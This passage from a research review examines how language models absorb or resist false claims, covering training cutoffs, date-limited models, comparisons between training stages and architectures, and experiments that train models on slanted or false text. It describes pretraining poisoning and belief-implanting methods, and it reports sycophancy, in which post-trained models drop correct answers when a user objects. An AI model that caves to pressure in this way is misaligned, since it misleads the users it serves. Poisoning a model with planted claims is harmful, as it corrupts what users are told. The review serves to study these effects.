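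### The last months and later training

Coverage is usually thin just before the cutoff because people go on writing about an event for years. Training text that ends in December includes the first reports of a rumour from November, but few of the articles that later examined it. Even if the text includes one early fact-check, a model trained on it may still belong, in effect, to the uncorrected period. The final drop in LLMLagBench came about one month before the stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, three months before for Google's Gemma 3 27B and ten months before for GPT-OSS-120B. A simple precaution is to leave out any claim that first appeared, or was first widely corrected, within about six months of a model's measured cutoff.

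Post-training can also introduce facts from after the end of pretraining. Developers often have newer models write the example answers, and *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these answers may contain later knowledge that is hard to detect. A few examples about a recent conspiracy theory could teach a model to reject it even though the pretraining text never mentions it. Testing the base model as well, where the developer has released it, can reveal whether the rejection comes from post-training.

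Post-training can also hide a model's knowledge. If the post-training examples teach a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, it will score lower on those questions even when its pretraining text extends past that date. Pęzik and colleagues therefore report refusals alongside scores.

The year a model gives when asked for the current year also seems to come from post-training. van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo 2 base models gave scattered answers, averaging between 2011 and 2016. After the first stage of post-training, the models answered 2023 every time, which was the most common year in the post-training data. A model's statement about its own cutoff may likewise reflect its post-training examples instead of the text it got its knowledge from.

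Telling a model to answer as of an earlier date doesn't recreate an earlier cutoff. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 this instruction, the share of answers that described the outcome as already known fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent.

### Asking the model whether a claim is new to it

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested whether a briefing on common persuasion techniques helps GPT-4o-mini judge unfamiliar claims. They needed false claims about subjects that the model's training could not have covered. A date after the model's October 2023 cutoff doesn't guarantee that a subject is new, so they added a two-stage check.

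The researchers started with 20 events or topics in the news after the training cutoff. They asked GPT-4o-mini when each one happened, whether the model had reliable knowledge of it, and which facts the model could recall. They excluded 12 because the model reported reliable earlier knowledge of them. The other eight included the March 2024 collapse of a Baltimore bridge and the Paris Olympics.

They then used a different model to generate 800 false claims about these eight subjects, and prompted GPT-4o-mini to judge each one and name the basis for its verdict. It reported having no reliable basis for 398 of the verdicts. For the rest, it cited general knowledge 370 times, only a resemblance to a known conspiracy theory 31 times, and recall of specific facts once.

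Guo and colleagues acknowledge that both stages rely on the model's self-reports and that neither inspects its training data. The retained subjects suggest that this is a real problem, because they include violent crime and allegations of election fraud, which any large model's training data covers extensively.

Such reports are more reliable from some models than from others. Qian and colleagues looked at facts that predated each model's measured cutoff but that the model had reported not knowing. GPT-5 still chose the right answer for 75 per cent of them, while GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, did so for 37 per cent, not far above guessing. The check may therefore have worked reasonably well on GPT-4o-mini, but it would be unreliable with GPT-5.

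Inventing the false claims protected the study better than checking the cutoff date did. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stated cutoff of January 2025 is later than the 2024 events. It reported no basis for 105 of the 240 false claims in the main test, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 108. They explain that the invented claims had never circulated, so a model's training data could cover an event without containing the false claim about it. Newly invented claims are therefore a good way to measure the baseline for falsehoods that appear in no training text.

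That baseline can already include some resistance. When GPT-4o-mini answered as simulated American adults without any briefing, it rated true claims 0.77 points more believable than false ones on a seven-point scale. The gap was 1.27 points for false claims on which it reported general knowledge and 0.28 for those on which it reported no basis. A low repeat rate on a claim in a model's training data therefore has to be compared with this baseline, not with zero.

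### Comparing an older model with its successor

A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in more than its cutoff, so a simple comparison on new claims could make a general improvement look like an effect of exposure. A *difference-in-differences* calculation, a method common in economics, is meant to remove the general change by using old claims as a reference. The numbers in this example are invented.

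| Repeat rate | Old claims, in both models' training text | New claims, in the successor's text only |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 10% |
| Successor | 12% | 18% |
| Change | −8 points | +8 points |

The successor does better on old claims and worse on new ones. The contrast between the two changes is

(18 − 10) − (12 − 20) = 16 points.

If general improvement alone would also have lowered the repeat rate on new claims by 8 points, the successor would have repeated 2 per cent of them without exposure. It repeated 18 per cent, so the estimated effect of exposure is 16 points. A positive result means that training on the claims, along with any corrections in the text, made the model more likely to repeat them. The result would be negative if the corrections had taught the model to resist the claims.

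The calculation assumes that, without exposure to the new claims, the repeat rate would have changed by the same number of points for both groups of claims. A new post-training recipe can easily break this assumption. Suppose the developer added examples that rebut famous old conspiracy theories, which cut the repeat rate by 8 points on old claims but would have cut it by only 2 on new ones. Without exposure, the successor would then have repeated 8 per cent of the new claims, so the true effect of exposure would be 10 points and the calculation would overstate it by 6. Old claims may also have gathered more corrections between the two cutoffs, which would also inflate the estimate.

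The estimate also depends on whether the fall is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. The repeat rate on old claims fell by two-fifths, from 20 to 12 per cent. If the rate on new claims would have fallen by the same proportion, from 10 to 6 per cent, the estimate is 12 points instead of 16.

A better reference would be a set of added claims that neither model can have seen in training. If both models repeated 10 per cent of these, the successor would not have become more resistant to unfamiliar claims in general. The fall on old claims would then need another explanation, and the best estimate of the effect of exposure would be the unadjusted rise of 8 points on new claims. This still assumes that the unseen claims are about as plausible as the new ones. Repeating the calculation on the true partner claims would show whether the successor had simply become more likely to answer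 "false".

Even a fairly large test gives an imprecise estimate, because the calculation combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 100 claims in each group, one answer per claim and independent errors, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 16-point estimate is about ±14 points.

### Models trained only on text up to a set date

Researchers in finance have built models that come closer to a controlled comparison. They want to test whether a language model can predict share prices from old news, so its training text must not include what happened next. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained versions of ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each only on text available by its cutoff date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extended the restriction to post-training, and one of its models was both pretrained and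 instruction-tuned only on text up to 1999.

Yan and colleagues' twelve DatedGPT models are particularly well suited to studying false claims. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models have the same architecture and training settings, so they differ mainly in their training text. For post-training, the researchers turned documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a list of connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This leaves little room for later facts to enter.

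Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. They trained each model on text in date order and saved a copy for each year from 2013 to 2024. A later copy has therefore seen more text as well as newer text, which makes differences between two years' copies harder to interpret than in DatedGPT.

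An investigator could ask every yearly model in either family about the same false claims and their true partners, and check whether the answers change in the year each claim appeared. Yearly steps are too coarse to separate the laboratories claim from its first rebuttals, but they would suit a falsehood that went uncorrected for two or three years.

The main weakness of these models is how little they know. Qian and colleagues tested 11 small models from three date-limited families, including the 2014 version of DatedGPT, and found accuracy close to guessing both before and after the cutoff. The largest difference was 4.1 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero. The DatedGPT models also score about the level of guessing, 23 to 26 per cent, on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge. If a model can't recall facts from its own training period, its failure to repeat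 a false claim isn't evidence that it resists false claims.

Exposure can still measurably affect such models. Yan and colleagues had them rate 61,290 company-days of news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. They compared the 2024 model's ratings with those of a model whose text ended the year before each headline. The difference between the two models' ratings helped predict the next day's return, which was about 0.26 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of difference. The 2024 model had apparently learned something about what happened after the headlines, though it may also have been slightly better at reading them. Perplexity on company news also began to rise around each model's cutoff. A graded score over many claims might therefore detect an effect that the models' plain answers would miss.

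Kelly and colleagues' largest model may be a better candidate, since Qian and colleagues did not test it and it does better on standard benchmarks. It averages 58.1 per cent on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, compared with 69.2 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of similar size. The gap is much wider on easy school science questions (54.4 against 81.8 per cent), so this model too may lack many of the facts that help larger models recognise a falsehood.

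## How can the effects of architecture, size and post-training be separated?

Comparing models by cutoff date works only if they differ in little else, but released models usually also differ in architecture, size, training text and post-training. An investigator needs pairs of models that differ in only one respect, and enough published detail to confirm that they match in the others.

### How much developers disclose

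In October 2026, Islam and Zaman checked what developers had published about the pretraining of 41 models, or groups of closely related models, from 17 families (*What Carries Forward?*, 2026). They used 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an existing scheme for grading AI developers. ChatGPT made a first pass through the documents, and both researchers then checked every score. The average score was 8.9 out of 24, and the highest was 18.

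The 14 entries whose developers gave substantial access to their training code and data scored between 14 and 18, while the 27 that offered little beyond the weights scored between 1 and 10. Part of that gap arises because releasing code and data earns points. Among those 27 entries, the developers of 23 disclosed how much text they had trained on, but only five disclosed how they had acquired it, two disclosed its mix of languages and none disclosed its mix of subjects. An outsider can therefore rarely tell whether two such models were trained on similar amounts of news.

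Later releases are not reliably better documented. In the audit's 24 comparisons between successive releases, the documentation score fell 11 times and rose six times. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its training sources and gave the proportion of each, but the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have no equivalent list. Models with the same family name were therefore not necessarily trained on the same text. The audit covers only models with public weights, and a model with a low score may still have useful partial documentation.

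### Four kinds of comparison

The usable comparisons are ranked here by how many unintended differences they leave.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Stages within one lineage | Design, size and pretraining text | Every ingredient of post-training, and often the prompt format |
| Sizes within one family | Usually the design and most of the text | Amount of training, small changes to the data and recipe |
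| Different architectures trained on the same data | Pretraining text and tokens | Several parts of the design, and training settings |
| Unrelated products | Nothing reliably | Everything |

The first comparison is between training stages, because the later model starts from the earlier one's weights. If the base model repeats the laboratories claim and its post-trained version rejects it, post-training or the prompt caused the difference. The reverse inference is weaker, since a preference acquired in pretraining can fade during fine-tuning. Comparing stages also can't show whether filtering the pretraining text helped, because both models were trained on the same text.

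Models in the same family often differ in more than size. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 used slightly different midtraining mixtures, with some extra filtering for the larger one. Outsiders know about this difference only because the Allen Institute published it.

### Why ten models can amount to two observations

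Suppose a tester questions ten models, five from each of two lineages, and finds that all five in the first lineage reject a claim and all five in the second repeat it. This looks like ten results. But the five models in each lineage inherited the same base weights, so an accident of one pretraining run would show up five times. Survey statisticians have a formula for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

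Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each lineage, and ρ is the correlation between models in the same lineage. Ten models in two lineages of five (n = 10, m = 5) have an effective number of 2.2 if ρ = 0.9, and only 3.3 if ρ = 0.5.

Even two may be too high a count. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that separately trained models are not independent either, because they share sources such as Common Crawl and newer models train on text that older ones generated.

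Models with different names can also share a lineage. For example, the Allen Institute's Tülu-3 models start from the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's ancestry, the method in *PhyloLM* (2024) can estimate it by comparing the tokens that different models produce in the same contexts. The method recovered known model families.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 base models with the instruction-tuned versions that post-training made from them. It tested whether social pressure, such as an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer, made each model drop a correct one. The base models did so in 23.3 per cent of cases and the instruction-tuned models in 16.3 per cent. The 7-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points when the questions are treated as the sample, but it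 is not distinguishable from zero when the 23 pairs of models are. The result is therefore solid for those 23 pairs but a poor guide to new models.

### Changing the architecture and keeping the data

Few studies vary the architecture while holding the training text fixed. Most language models are *transformers*, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on any earlier token directly. *State-space models* instead compress the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five pairs of models, each consisting of a Pythia transformer and a Mamba state-space model of similar size. Both families were trained on the Pile and split text into tokens in the same way.

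The researchers chose 111 simple facts, such as national capitals and the writers of famous books. They first asked each model for each fact without any help, then placed a false version of it among unrelated true statements and asked again. Each fact had six false versions, making 666 tests per model. The table leaves out the smallest pair because both models often failed to pick up the planted statement.

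| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known unaided, of 111 | Planted falsehoods repeated, of 666 |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million parameters | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 |

The transformers repeated nearly every planted statement. The state-space models did so less often in all four pairs, including on facts that both models in a pair had learned. Most of the state-space models could use a planted statement when they had not learned the fact. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, for instance, gave the planted true answer for seven of the eight facts it had not learned.

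The worked examples at the start of each prompt called for an answer from the text alone, so a model that repeated the planted falsehood was following the prompt. The difference may reflect how closely each kind of model follows its context, and it is not evidence that state-space models are better at rejecting falsehoods. Following the context less closely is a drawback when the context is right. The effect also varies a lot with size. The 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model repeated 28 per cent of the falsehoods, and the 2.8-billion-parameter one repeated 85 per cent.

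The evidence on recall is less clear. Sadi and colleagues conclude that architecture made no difference to recall, because each 2.8-billion-parameter model answered 3 of 200 hard questions correctly. With scores that low, a difference would be hard to detect. On the 111 easier facts, the Mamba model scored higher in every pair. Some of that gap may come from the form of the question, because the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model oddly scored lower than the 410-million-parameter one. It is still unclear whether two architectures learn different things from the same text.

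The Allen Institute has produced a larger pair, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues built the hybrid by replacing three-quarters of the original's attention layers with recurrent layers, which also keep a running summary. After midtraining, the hybrid scored 73.6 on general question answering, and the original scored 71.3. The two models were trained similarly but not identically. The hybrid's midtraining used the more filtered mixture made for the 32-billion-parameter model, larger batches of text and an average of two runs.

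Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared the same two models one token at a time. The hybrid gave the correct next token about 4 per cent more probability on average when that token was a content word, such as a noun, and about 2 per cent more when it was a function word, such as "of". Its advantage nearly vanished on long repeated phrases. Neither paper tested false claims, but both models are public, so anyone could test them on paired true and false claims with search off.

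### Switching reasoning on and off

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate than most because some models can use the same weights either to reason at length before answering or to reply directly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared a small Qwen3 model's answers to trivia questions in both modes. Reasoning turned 12.3 per cent of the answers from wrong to right and 5.4 per cent from right to wrong. A test of false claims should count changes in both directions, because the net gain of 7 points does not show how many answers became wrong.

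Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models resist misleading prompts. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), reasoning added 9.9 points to a Qwen model's accuracy and 13.0 points to a Hunyuan model's when the prompt contained no extra information. When the prompt contained misleading information, the gain shrank to 2 or 3 points for Qwen and could turn into a loss for Hunyuan. By contrast, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that models resisted persuasion much better when they reasoned. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that sources with impossible statistics had almost the same influence on three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off.

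Turning reasoning off may reduce it without eliminating it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) shows that Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with reasoning off, compared with about 11,400 with it on. Some developers also release the two modes as separate models. OLMo 3.1 Think and OLMo 3.1 Instruct have different weights, so comparing them mixes the effect of reasoning with that of post-training.

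### Firmness, push and flip

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of training stages. *Sycophancy* here means giving up a correct answer because someone suggests a wrong one. A model may do this because the suggestion had a large effect or because the model only slightly preferred the correct answer before the suggestion. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish these causes, so the study measures the suggestion's effect and the model's initial preference separately.

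Let â be the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question, and let x be the answer given in a suggestion s. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities for the answers when it sees only the question, and p(· | s) its probabilities when it also sees the suggestion.

firmness: gap₀ = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x)

remaining lead: gap(s) = log p(â | s) − log p(x | s)

push = gap₀ − gap(s)

Firmness (gap₀) is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested answer, x. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A *flip* occurs when x becomes the model's top answer. This requires a push at least as large as gap₀, but such a push doesn't guarantee a flip, because a third answer may rank first.

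A count of flips can rank one model as more resistant than another even though the suggestion moved it further. For example, a model with a lead of 1.0 gives its own answer about 2.7 times the probability of the suggested one. If a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, its lead falls to −0.5 and it flips. A second model starts with a lead of 4.0, or about 55 to 1. If the same suggestion pushes it by 3.0, twice as far, its lead is still 1.0 and it keeps its answer.

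Yao and colleagues tested 13 *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved at successive stages of training) from OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They count five lineages, but Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1 Instruct share a base model, so the checkpoints come from four pretraining runs.

The researchers took questions from four multiple-choice sets. They asked each question alone and then with each of 40 sentences naming an option, such as "I think the answer is B". Every sentence had one version naming the right option and another naming a fixed wrong option. The speaker could be the user, a professor or a stranger, and could sound hesitant or insistent. One sentence mentioned an option without endorsing it. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. They sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by how far the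 right option led, so that they could compare models at equal leads.

### What pretraining and post-training each contribute

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also ranked speakers in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions did. The researchers picked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor had more influence than a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across five post-trained versions and four question sets, the direction was the same in the base and post-trained models in 196 of 200 cases.

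"Deference" may overstate some of this. The sentence that only mentioned an option had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Much of the effect therefore comes from the letter appearing in the prompt, and only the remainder can reflect who endorsed it. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion added about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention.

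Post-training increased the models' leads by a factor of two to twenty, while their accuracy on general knowledge rose by at most 3 points. It did not make suggestions less influential, and in three of the families it made suggestions from a professor or the user more influential. The post-trained models flipped less often in this test mainly because they started with larger leads. A larger lead also makes a model harder to correct when it has learned a falsehood.

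The second finding is that every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model, at every level of firmness, when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. After the model had answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the firmest fifth. The released models gave up loosely held answers more than half the time, and the firmest fifth in 6 to 52 per cent of cases.

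No single training stage accounts for how readily models give way to objections. Tülu-3 gave way most after its first stage, training on example answers, and less after preference training. OLMo-2 gave way more after each stage. Objections that named a different answer were more effective, persuading the post-trained models 61 to 100 per cent of the time. The same words persuaded them 12 to 52 per cent of the time when placed before the question.

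The conversational result calls for caution. It covers only three base models, because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. A base model also has little training in taking turns, so it may keep its answer because it treats the objection as more text. The pattern is less consistent when the user names an alternative. Llama-3.1's base model then switched on about half the questions regardless of how firm its first answer was, and Qwen2.5's released version kept its firmest answers better than its base model did.

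Two checks support the main findings. First, giving base models prompts in the chat format, and assistants prompts in plain text, neither created nor removed the behaviour. Second, in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the influence of false claims did not shrink with size, and the extra resistance still came from post-training. But the study includes no models that reason before answering, and it measures only the first letter of each reply.

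Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute more of this deference to post-training, reporting that base models give in to misleading cues much less than their post-trained versions do. Yao and colleagues argue that counting changed answers misses the deference already present in base models. That explains only part of the disagreement, because the post-trained models in their own single-message test changed their answers less often. The choice of cues may explain more of it, since Gupta and colleagues also used cues closer to a conversation, such as a fake earlier reply from the assistant.

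### Size changes what post-training does

De Marez and colleagues found that the effects of size and post-training can't be measured separately and then added. They tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on 13 kinds of prompt, eight of which endorsed a wrong answer, and judged each model by the kind that was most damaging. In 17 of the 23 pairs of models with and without post-training, the post-trained version was more robust. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Below 7 billion parameters, the losses in robustness from post-training tended to be much larger than the gains.

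They also split robustness into two parts, which correspond to firmness and push. Post-training greatly increased the models' preference for the true answer. After adjusting for each model's general level of confidence, they found no clear change in how far pressure moved it. This agrees with Yao and colleagues that the gain comes from firmness. Larger post-trained models preferred the true answer more strongly and were also somewhat harder to move, whereas larger base models showed only the stronger preference. The direction of an effect in a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore not hold for a 30-billion-parameter one, even within the same family.

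### When the false claim comes with an argument

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, published that July, used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a persuasive paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. They compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their measure is

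susceptibility = (known questions on which the model adopts the false answer) / (known questions) × 100,

where a known question is one that the model answers correctly without the paragraph. The paragraph appeared in the same message as the question, in a separate message from the user, or as if the assistant had supplied it. The table averages the paper's results for the last two placements over its three question sets.

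| Model | User's message: base | User's message: tuned | Assistant's message: base | Assistant's message: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.1 | 70.6 | 63.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 80.9 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5 | 70.7 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.9 | 77.1 | 61.8 | 74.4 |

Every tuned model adopted more falsehoods from the user than its base model did. Han and colleagues describe this as a shift of trust from the assistant's text to the user's. That description fits Llama-3, but the other three models also became more susceptible to the assistant's text. After tuning, Qwen2.5 was still more susceptible to the assistant's text than to the user's.

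Three of these four pairs, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, are also in the study by Yao and colleagues, where post-training made models flip less in a single message. Newer models therefore can't explain the different results, so the difference must come from the tests. Yao and colleagues used a single sentence, while Han and colleagues used a paragraph of argument and an instruction to choose an answer "based on the document". A model that has learned to follow instructions will follow that one more reliably. The paragraph may also push models hard enough to overcome the larger leads, but Han and colleagues did not measure leads, so their figures can't confirm this.

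A further test suggests that the instruction mattered. When Han and colleagues told the models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's susceptibility on one question set fell by about 69 per cent of its earlier value, and GPT-4o mini's by about 20 per cent. The susceptibility of the four open models hardly changed.

Results from later models mostly narrow the finding rather than overturn it. De Marez and colleagues tested models including the newer Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and found that post-training usually helped above 7 billion parameters. However, they tested the models against short endorsements, not paragraphs of argument. Outsiders can't run this comparison on the strongest commercial models because the developers don't release the base versions.

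### Resisting a prompt and not having absorbed a claim

None of these results shows whether a model has absorbed a false claim from its training text. In the notation above, that depends on which answer leads when the model is asked only the question, while resistance to a prompt depends on how the added text changes that lead. A model could correctly deny the laboratories claim with search off and then accept it from a user who insists, or it could have learned the claim as fact and keep repeating it after a user corrects it.

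The studies by Yao et al., De Marez et al. and Han et al. also count only questions that the model first answers correctly. This makes sense for measuring the effect of pressure, but it excludes every falsehood the model had already absorbed. A low flip rate in these studies is therefore not evidence that pretraining made the model resistant to popular falsehoods.

Yao and colleagues report a more relevant result in an appendix, which gives each model's accuracy before any suggestion. Their question sets include TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, an academic test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

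| Released model | MMLU: base | MMLU: released | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 56 | 57 | 38 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | 64 | 67 | 41 | 58 |
| Tülu-3 | 64 | 64 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 | 71 | 71 | 62 | 68 |
| Mistral | 58 | 58 | 39 | 54 |

After post-training, accuracy on misconceptions rose by 6 to 17 points, while academic knowledge barely changed. In OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, the two models with intermediate checkpoints, nearly all of the gain came in the first stage of post-training. This suggests that post-training helps models reject familiar falsehoods while adding little to their knowledge.

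The cause could still be something other than better judgement of what is true. The base models answered in plain text and the released ones in a chat format. TruthfulQA has been public for years, so its questions may be in the post-training data. Its correct answers also tend to be more cautious, which would favour a model that had only learned to doubt. Testing the same stages on unpublished pairs of true and false claims, in one format, would help rule out these explanations.

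## What happens when models are deliberately trained on false claims?

Researchers can't be sure why released models differ in their resistance to false claims, because the developers chose how to train them. Researchers can remove much of that doubt by choosing T and T′ themselves, training one copy of a model on a false claim and another on matched text without that claim.

Experiments have shown that training a model on false text can change its answers. They differ greatly in how much false text they used and in how far the change spread.

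### Repeating a falsehood about a familiar fact

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) further pretrained Qwen2.5 models in four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 simple facts. Each fact had a plausible wrong alternative, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal. Both versions appeared in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. The researchers varied the share of the text that gave the wrong answer, and the rest gave the right one. The ranges in the table cover all four model sizes.

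| Share of text giving the wrong answer | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model |

According to the paper's abstract, "moderate" doses of 50 to 100 per cent flipped more than 55 per cent of answers, but the detailed results reach that level only at doses of 90 per cent and above. At 50 per cent, the models still gave the right answer at least about as often as the wrong one. Typically, 25 to 35 per cent of answers matched neither version. That share changed little with the dose, so more false text mostly turned right answers into wrong ones.

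A model's preference on a fact tended to stay stable for many checkpoints and then flip suddenly. The effect was weaker in Russian. After training on English text, the models also gave fewer right answers to Russian questions, but their answers more often became unclear instead of switching to the planted false answer.

The abstract also says that the training left overall performance intact, but the detailed results contradict this. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell severely, while extra pretraining without the falsehoods caused only a modest drop. Early in training, the models defended their wrong answers coherently, for example explaining that helium has four protons. After about 1,000 steps, their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Some of the wrong answers at high doses therefore came from damaged models, which are a poor guide to how a working chatbot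 would learn a false claim.

The extra training data was also far more concentrated than anything on the web, because it covered only these 52 items, at roughly 240,000 tokens per fact. The result at 10 per cent is the most relevant to a widely rebutted claim, because the right answer appeared nine times as often as the wrong one. At that level the models rarely gave the wrong answer, and the original models may have made some of the same errors.

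### A small share of slanted text in pretraining

Graf and colleagues estimated how often web comments get through a developer's filters, and also tested how such text affects a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary web text, with slanted text making up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. The slanted text favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna.

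The researchers then used 20 new questions for each pair of names to measure how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer praising the promoted name than to the same answer with the names swapped. For three of the five model sizes, the table shows the change in percentage points compared with a model of the same size trained without slanted text. Fine-tuning here means training on example chats and safety answers that contained none of the slanted text.

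| Model size | Base: 0.001% | Base: 0.01% | Base: 0.1% | Fine-tuned: 0.001% | Fine-tuned: 0.01% | Fine-tuned: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, the slanted text moved the largest base model by 19.0 points, from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points, which is one or two of the 60 questions and may be chance. Slanted text without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which looked more like ordinary prose, moved the base model by 18.2 points and the fine-tuned model by −0.3.

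At the lowest dose, the effect on base models grew with model size, but this isn't good evidence that larger models are more susceptible. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage of slanted text, the largest model's training data contained 20 times as many slanted tokens as the smallest's. Those tokens came from only 40 short passages per experiment, so at the highest dose each passage must have appeared roughly 25,000 times in the largest model's training text.

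The experiment tested brand preferences rather than factual claims. Whether Boeing is better than Airbus has no settled answer, and models trained without slanted text scored close to 50 per cent, so the slanted text had little existing preference to overcome. Text making a claim about weapons laboratories has to outweigh rebuttals and everything else the model has learned about the subject. These doses are therefore a poor guide to how much text it would take to make a model repeat a false claim.

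Fine-tuning may also have hidden the preference without removing it, in which case it might reappear with a different prompt or after further training. Graf and colleagues questioned the base models in the same format as the slanted text but the fine-tuned models in a chat format, so part of the drop may come from the change of format. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), the earlier study from which they took their pairs of names, found that models still consistently favoured the promoted option after post-training, in both factual and product comparisons. It is therefore unclear from the two studies how much of a slant post-training removes.

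### Three tests of how deeply a model absorbs a claim

A model trained on a false claim can repeat it when asked directly but ignore it everywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested what they call *belief depth*, or how much a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each of 24 false claims, they trained a separate copy of the model on 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

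The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about events after the model's cutoff, and some misreported events that its training text covered. Others contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, or contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues looked for three signs of depth.

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. A model trained to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes, instead of 350°F, might have to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
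- **Robustness:** whether the claim survives challenges. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether probes of the model's activations classify the planted claim as true.

The planted claims, except the most absurd, generally passed the tests of generality and robustness. The models used them in practical tasks and often defended them in debate with details from the training documents. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, which changed its position partway through in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. The claims also carried over from English training documents to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, a stronger transfer than Churina and colleagues found.

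Different tests sometimes gave different results. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Tests of the laboratories claim could likewise give different results depending on whether the model is asked for a briefing or a fact-check.

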